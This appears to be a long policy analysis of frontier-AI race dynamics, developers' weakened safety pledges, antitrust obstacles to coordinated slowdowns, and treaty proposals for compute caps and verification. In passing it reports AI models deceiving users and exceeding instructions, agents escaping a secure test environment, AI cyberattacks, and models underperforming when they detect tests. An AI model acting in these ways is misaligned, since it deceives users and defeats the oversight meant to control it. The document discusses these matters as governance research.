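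Some plaintiffs want courts to act before a catastrophe. Eight U.S. states have sued OpenAI, and some of their demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless developers can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). On 12 November, four non-profit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on recent cyberattacks by AI systems and on the companies' own warnings. The complaint was filed under California's Unfair Competition Law and calls five practices unlawful, including AI systems improving themselves and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's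 *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court had ruled on these claims when the groups sued.

A judge who granted such an order would have to decide which models it covered and what evidence would be enough to lift it. Those are a regulator's decisions, and a court has no testing staff to help make them. The groups may not get that far, because private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if the practice they complain about has already caused them to lose money or property, and that is hard to show for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

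## What competition between developers does to safety

A developer that spends an extra month on safety may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that doesn't. In 2025 and 2026 this pressure led developers to weaken their promises to stop or hold back, although they still held back particular models. A joint promise to slow down would relieve the pressure, but it might be illegal under American antitrust law.

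### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

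A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Capability decides the race when µ is large, but a team can easily win by cutting precautions when µ is small.

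Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%, but its AI becomes slightly more likely to fail if it wins:

gain from winning more often: 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008

loss from a riskier win: 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005

Each team gains by cutting precautions, so both keep cutting until the gain from a further cut only equals the loss, at a safety level of 0.5. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If both had taken complete precautions, each would have had an even chance of a safe win, and so an expected payoff of 0.5.

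The race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, its best strategy is to set its safety level at half that capability. The more capable team wins, with an average capability of 2/3, so its average safety is 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 67%. If each team also knows its rival's capability, the leader has to stay ahead of a rival that is willing to drop every precaution, so its safety level can be no higher than its lead. With capabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the leader's safety would be 0.1 and the chance of disaster 90%.

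The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More hostility between teams raises the risk in this model, and so does adding teams, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Making skill more important always reduces the danger. For two fully hostile teams that each know only their own capability, doubling µ, the importance of skill, from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 33%.

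### How well the model fits

Today's developers know a lot about one another's capabilities, since they sell their AI systems and publish test scores. The model therefore gives some reason to worry about a testing body publishing precise rankings, because a leader could learn from them how little time it has to spare. But the teams in the model learn nothing about one another's precautions. A report that a rival has good safeguards could make a developer less afraid that being careful will make it lose.

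*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. That is reasonable for an epidemic, but a developer whose AI system wrecks one company's network can expect to suffer more than its rivals. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), only developers that skip precautions bear the risk, but they also advance faster.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that when the winner of a race gains a sizeable advantage, the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The intuition is that a developer that holds back would still suffer a disaster caused by somebody else.

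The assumption that only one developer can win fits AI worst, because a developer a few months behind can still sell its models. This could change if AI takes over much of the research, because a small lead might then grow quickly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has sped up progress drastically since about the summer.

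The model is also too optimistic in assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. In 2026 several companies' AI models attacked outside systems, and a developer in third place could release a dangerous one too. But the assumption that safety always slows development is too pessimistic. Customers want AI models that follow instructions, and some of the work that makes a model safer also makes it easier to sell.

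### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. The Financial Times had reported that some testers were given days, while earlier testers had months. OpenAI was automating more of its testing, so the shorter reviews did not necessarily include fewer tests, but designing new tests is still slow.

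Developers have also made their own safety rules depend on what their rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its plan for managing severe risks, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. According to OpenAI (2026), the framework was still the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

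These are real conditions, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. The condition on overall risk is also weaker than it looks. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, a second one may add less to the total risk, which makes the condition easier to meet.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed a commitment to pause if the protections required for a level of capability were not ready (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, 2026). It also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders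 who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. The version in force since July has an appendix of commitments related to competitors (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

The two-team example partly supports Anthropic's reasoning. If one team returned to complete safety while its rival stayed at 0.5, the careful team would win only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to about 44%. A company that expects this result has little reason to make the sacrifice. But a promise to stop was valuable mainly because it would hold when stopping was expensive, and Anthropic gave it up before the government had put anything in its place.

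Google DeepMind made a similar point in the February 2025 version of its safety framework, which recommends some protections for the whole industry because they would do little good if only one company adopted them. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor.

People at the leading developers describe the same pressure. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that acknowledged an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Investors also have a lot at stake. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety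 slowdown* (2026) estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

### When developers hold back anyway

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. The model had also gone beyond what users asked without checking with them, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI was releasing models in quick succession at the time. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

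OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is the best evidence so far that a developer under heavy competition will give up a release for safety. However, OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold it, because customers would soon have noticed that the model deceived them and exceeded its instructions. It might not have had that reason if the model had endangered only people other than its customers. The company was also under unusual scrutiny. Two days earlier, Fortune had reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped from a secure test environment and that the company was pausing training for a second time.

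Anthropic has also delayed training. Its CEO, Amodei, disclosed the delay on 30 November, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Rivals can copy good practices as well as bad ones. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Anthropic (2026) says it intended its September 2023 policy to be "exportable", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within nine months. In a later governance document, OpenAI credits METR with the idea of such policies, so part of the resemblance may come from a shared source. Something similar happened in September 2026, when Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access and, within days, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, which would make embedded evaluators compulsory (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety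 pledges still don't solve*).

Developers are most likely to copy safety practices that cost little or improve their reputation, and publishing a safety framework does both. They are less likely to copy a promise to stop work, which is expensive and doesn't improve their reputation. Anthropic made such a promise and later withdrew it.

### Many rivals or one

In the race model, the safest number of developers is one, since a team without rivals has no reason to cut precautions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. Many people find the prospect of a single developer more frightening than the race. A company or government with the only very powerful AI could decide who may use it and on what terms, and perhaps use it to keep power permanently. Nobody else would have a comparable system to help them resist this, or even notice it. With several competing developers,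 customers could switch to another one, and a government would find it harder to control the technology by controlling one company.

Fortune (2026) reported that in August David Sacks accused Amodei of believing that frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute". Rivals can also check one another's work. In September Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX's AI division, proposed that the large American developers and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release. A competitor is unlikely to test leniently, but it may exaggerate what it finds and would learn its rival's secrets.

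In the model, every successful AI counts as a success for the world, even if its owner then abuses it, so the model can't settle this disagreement. A team's hostility toward a rival may be justified if the team has good reason to fear what the rival would do after winning.

A safety rule could reduce the risk of disaster without eliminating a competitor if it applied to both teams in the example and neither could break it. With a required safety level of 0.9, the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 10%. Each team would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.45. A government could impose such a rule, or the developers could try to agree on one.

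### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Amodei proposed an agreement on 12 September. His plan begins with the embedded evaluators, who would verify that each company kept its commitments. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, and governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm that they were. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger.

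The obstacle to a joint pause by developers is section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output, without hearing the justification. An agreement between companies to stop developing and releasing products is, in form, an agreement to limit output.

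Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, in Felstead's analysis |
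|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which triggers the pauses | Medium, because one company's failed test still holds back another's product |
| The developers formally agree to pause together | High, because a court may condemn it automatically |
| A law requires the pause | Largely none, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

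The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties for cheating, would also be evidence of an agreement in an antitrust case. A safety defence might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself could be too dangerous. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. Companies would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. If 50 million subscribers paid $20 a month and a slowdown made the service worth 10% less, they would lose $100 million a month, and the damages would be $300 million for each month.

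### The waiver request and the lawsuit

Amodei had anticipated the problem, writing that the government need not take part in the companies' talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. Musk and Demis Hassabis also responded favourably that day.

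Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed nationwide class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the four companies had agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking for regulation. They also cite the employees' July statement as an early sign of coordination (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

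The claim that the companies made a deal looks weak on the public facts. Several executives praised the same essay, which is not obviously an agreement, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna after the supposed deal. But the suit shows that companies can be taken to court even when they have done very little.

Some senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and an exemption at once (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the administration called the companies' efforts "moat-digging", meaning that they wanted to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern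 the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also call the request a ruse, though they would allow structured safety talks. The suspicion has some basis. A slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage, and Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed one (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, though at least one was open to it. The most common view was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another thought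 a standards organisation could work within existing law, and a third preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the developers' incentives had already proved inadequate.

Federal guidance would be enough for much of what the companies need to discuss. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The Justice Department and the FTC are also revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which date from 2000 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026)). The new guidelines could state plainly that developers may share test methods and incident reports. Guidance would not be enough for an agreement to delay models, because customers and state attorneys general could still sue. A law that sets the conditions for a delay is much safer than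 a private deal, and it would also bind a developer that refused to sign.

Developers face little legal risk when they agree only on general principles. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announced ten principles that came out of talks King Charles III had started in September. Participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the reception. BNN Bloomberg's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and always under human control. The foundation says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. The principles include no penalty for a company that ignores them, so a developer that fears losing to a less careful rival has the same reason to hurry as before.

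## Deciding what an international agreement would limit

States can limit only what they can define and count. Nuclear treaties mostly limited things that were scarce, bulky or visible from space, such as plutonium and missile silos. Under an AI agreement, states could similarly count chips and very large training runs. It would be harder to count finished models, which anyone can copy, or the research ideas that let developers do more with fewer chips.

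### What the nuclear and biological treaties counted

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international ownership of atomic energy. A new authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. The plan drew on a report by scientists and officials who doubted that inspectors could stop a government from diverting material from its own plants. Under international ownership, any dangerous plant in national hands would be a violation, so nobody would have to judge a government's intentions. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto, so the plan failed, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

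The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, left nuclear plants under national control. Five countries kept their weapons. The other members promised not to make any and accepted inspections by the IAEA, which keeps accounts of their nuclear material. The IAEA measures this material in units of roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, which it sets at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Accounting for this material works because nobody can build a bomb without it, and it is radioactive and takes large plants to produce. The treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea left.

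The United States and the Soviet Union based their arms-control agreements on counting weapons. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles, because satellites could photograph silos and submarines. Satellite photographs could not show how many warheads each missile carried, and both countries went on to add more warheads. The START I treaty of 1991 therefore limited each side to 6,000 warheads as well as 1,600 missiles and bombers. Compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was simpler to check because the treaty banned a whole class of land-based missiles, so a single one was a violation.

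The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors and sets no numerical limits. A laboratory can grow a large stock of a microbe from a tiny sample, and a vaccine factory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons factory. The convention therefore bans microbes and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether a stock is legal depends on its purpose. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing, as Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

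### What an AI agreement could limit

A limit on training compute or chips takes effect before a dangerous model exists. Limiting dangerous abilities instead would target the harm more directly, but states would have to agree on the tests as well as the limit, and a model may underperform or behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

A limit on uses forbids particular applications of a model without restricting the model itself. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise is easy to make, but as with the Biological Weapons Convention, other states can't easily see whether it is being kept.

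A limit on automated AI research would address the fear that AI will improve itself faster than people can check the results, but it is the hardest of these limits to define. AI already writes most of the code at the major developers, so a complete ban would stop ordinary work. A partial ban would need a measure, such as how long AI systems may work on a new model before a person has to approve the next step, and none of the international proposals below includes one.

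### A draft ban on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, to be catastrophic if developers build it with anything like present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence, possibly for decades.

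The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft treats any unauthorised development above its numerical limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Baruch's plan took a similar approach to national plants.

The main limits apply to training compute:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
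| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, approved techniques only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. They could keep running those models but could not improve them much. If a model was trained with 10^26 FLOP, they could use only a thousandth of that compute to train it further.

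Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict how much compute would produce a dangerous model. They point out that earlier treaties also set limits below what states already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which measured warships by displacement, required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large ships.

A state could evade the limits by training models in secret, so the draft also covers chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. States would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Private owners could keep their chips, although some small owners might have to house them in a larger data centre and use them remotely. The US and China could also cap yearly chip production, so that no country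 could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

The figure of 16 follows from the compute limits. In the low-precision arithmetic often used for training, an H100 can realistically manage about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would need

10^22 / (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^5 seconds, or about a week,

to reach the level at which monitoring starts. Reaching the banned level would take 100 times as long, about two years. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore do some training that should have been monitored, but would find it impractical to train a banned model.

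That calculation holds only if training methods stand still. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10^22 FLOP would achieve what 10^24 FLOP achieves now after

log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years,

and the small cluster could then do it in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

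The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over many sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. A technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is an American precedent for this. It made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case when similar information appeared elsewhere. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people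 have the skills for the AI research they want to restrict. But these people work in many countries and mostly need only computers. The research limits look like the weakest part of the draft, and without them the compute limits would become largely ineffective within about four years.

Critics worry that a halt would help authoritarian governments, because it involves concentrating chips in a few places and monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good reply for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doubts that would be accepting certain surveillance in return for a speculative benefit.

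One of the draft's assumptions may also be out of date. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem able to do much AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can substantially automate AI development, an agreement would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up its own development, a treaty negotiated in 2027 would have to cover the use of existing models for research, which is much harder to observe than a large training run.

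### Certifying countries instead of models

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new international organisation would set minimum standards for regulating AI and certify the countries that met them. Licensing companies and testing models would remain the job of each country's own regulator. Certified countries would refuse to import goods that contained, or were made using, AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell AI chips to those countries.

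The scheme resembles aviation safety regulation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national regulators, and the United States can stop foreign airlines from adding American routes if their home country regulates them poorly. A similar scheme for AI would let one country test models through a government institute and another through a supervised industry body, provided both met the standard. The international organisation would assess dozens of regulators instead of each new model, and it could revise the standards without a new treaty.

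Certification would still depend on a standard for distinguishing good regulation from bad, and evaluators don't yet agree on how to test a model. A regulator might also follow the rules on paper but overlook violations by a national champion. The trade ban would be hard to apply because so many companies now use AI to write software, and a customs officer can't tell which model helped make a product. A ban on selling chips would be easier to enforce. The scheme also leaves out military AI, so a government could move a restricted project into its defence ministry.

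### OpenAI's changing proposal

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Under their proposal, an international authority could inspect projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested that the leading projects might agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grew each year. They wanted the scheme to exclude less powerful models, including open-source ones.

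OpenAI gave less weight to such an authority in its proposals in the summer and autumn of 2026. Altman's July article in the *Financial Times* still named the IAEA as a model but proposed a forum led by the United States. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for a mechanism to connect national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reports.

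Two days later Altman spoke at the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, he said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. Taken literally, that is stricter than the 2023 proposal, because a developer would need the evidence before training began. He asked governments for milder measures, including common standards for testing and human oversight, fast incident reporting, and secure channels between governments and technical experts.

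OpenAI has since returned to the idea of a limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news summary from 1 December, describes its plan to restrict how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and the limits would change as confidence in safety grew. OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be.

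OpenAI suggests perplexity as one measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if ten tokens were equally likely. Because perplexity is continuous, states could see a model approaching a threshold. But a developer can greatly improve a model through later training that doesn't aim at predicting text, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, so OpenAI is right to want other tests alongside perplexity.

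### The declarations of autumn 2026

Governments have so far agreed on aims and procedures, but not on a numerical limit. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (21 September 2026) calls for compulsory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when models cross capability thresholds. The statement doesn't specify those thresholds or what the states would do once they met.

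The Finnish copy lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, as well as the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, put the number at 21 countries. Neither the United States nor China is on the Finnish list.

On 9 November nine governments and nine companies, including Britain, France, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a second text, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models and a standard format for publishing results that aren't sensitive. The developers also committed to mechanisms for shutting down models they control, even during training and internal use, which most release rules don't cover. But the declaration doesn't specify when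 a developer must use the mechanism. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak.

Britain wants to go further when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

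- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham presented the plan with a warning about AI that improves itself without human direction, but none of the guardrails limits automated research. UK AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These could matter more than the guardrails, because states need a common way to measure a model before they can agree on a limit. Krasodomski argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. In September President Trump said the US "rejects" a global approach,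 according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Some governments want a binding treaty. At the General Assembly, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Pakistan supported pacing frontier AI but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

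### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Pakistan's worry has a nuclear parallel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology, a bargain that was easier to arrange than an AI version would be. Most power reactors run on uranium with less than 5% uranium-235, while a bomb normally needs about 90%, so inspectors can allow one and forbid the other. AI models have no such gap, because a model that can find software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Opponents of a treaty conclude that a cap would sacrifice useful models along with dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues answer that people could go on using existing models and developing specialised ones. That would preserve most of today's benefits, but not the potentially large benefits of better general models.

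Unlike plutonium, a trained model can be easily copied. One leaked copy can become thousands, and no inspector can prove that a state has deleted its last one. Opponents therefore expect any treaty to fail, while supporters conclude that states should act before a model is trained, when its developers still need the chips. Supporters are right about the timing, but acting before training does not protect against dangerous models whose weights are already public.

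New ideas also undermine a limit on training compute more than a limit on plutonium. A better bomb design can use less plutonium, but it will always need some kilograms of it. No similar minimum is known for the compute needed to train a dangerous model, so a fixed cap becomes less effective every year that research continues. The United States and the Soviet Union had a related problem after SALT I, when they kept to the limits on launchers but added warheads.

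The best argument for the comparison with nuclear arms control is that a few companies control the supply of AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce those processors. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips need. Uranium supply is less concentrated because many countries can mine it, but China is building its own chip industry.

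Large data centres are also hard to hide because of their size and their demand for electricity. How much this helps depends on the cap. The table shows how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find a cluster, and how long the cluster would take to reach each of three possible caps at the same realistic speed as before.

| H100s or equivalent | Can governments find it? | 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's ban) | 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 10^26 FLOP (California threshold) |
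|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Very hard | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

To enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP, governments would have to find clusters of 1,000 chips, and even the draft's supporters are unsure whether governments could do so. A declared data centre with 100,000 chips could exceed the cap in an afternoon, so inspectors would also have to know what its chips were doing. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would be far easier to enforce, because a violator would need either several years or a cluster large enough that governments could probably find it. But it would allow training runs 100 times larger than MIRI considers prudent.

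A sensible first agreement would therefore combine a register of chips with a high cap, and lower the cap as detection improved. Nuclear negotiators made a similar compromise in 1963. They banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal, because those were hard to detect from abroad. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons.

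## Checking whether states comply

A treaty that limits AI training needs inspectors who can discover a violation before the banned model is finished. Inspectors could probably do this at declared data centres once engineers have secured several devices that are still in early development. Undeclared chips are much harder to find, and each year better algorithms reduce the number a state would need to hide.

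### How much to detect, and how soon

IAEA inspectors are supposed to notice if a state diverts a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, such as 8 kg of plutonium, before the state can turn it into a bomb. They therefore have to check more often when the material could be converted faster. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready would need 7 to 10 days to make bomb parts from plutonium metal, one to three months if the plutonium were still in spent reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months if it started with low-enriched uranium.

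For AI, the equivalent of plutonium is computing time. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 100,000 of them would reach the limit after

10^26 / (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

With 10,000 chips it would take about 290 days. Either way, the violator uses about 2.9 million chip-days, which is the closest thing to a significant quantity. Newer chips and less precise arithmetic can cut these times by more than half.

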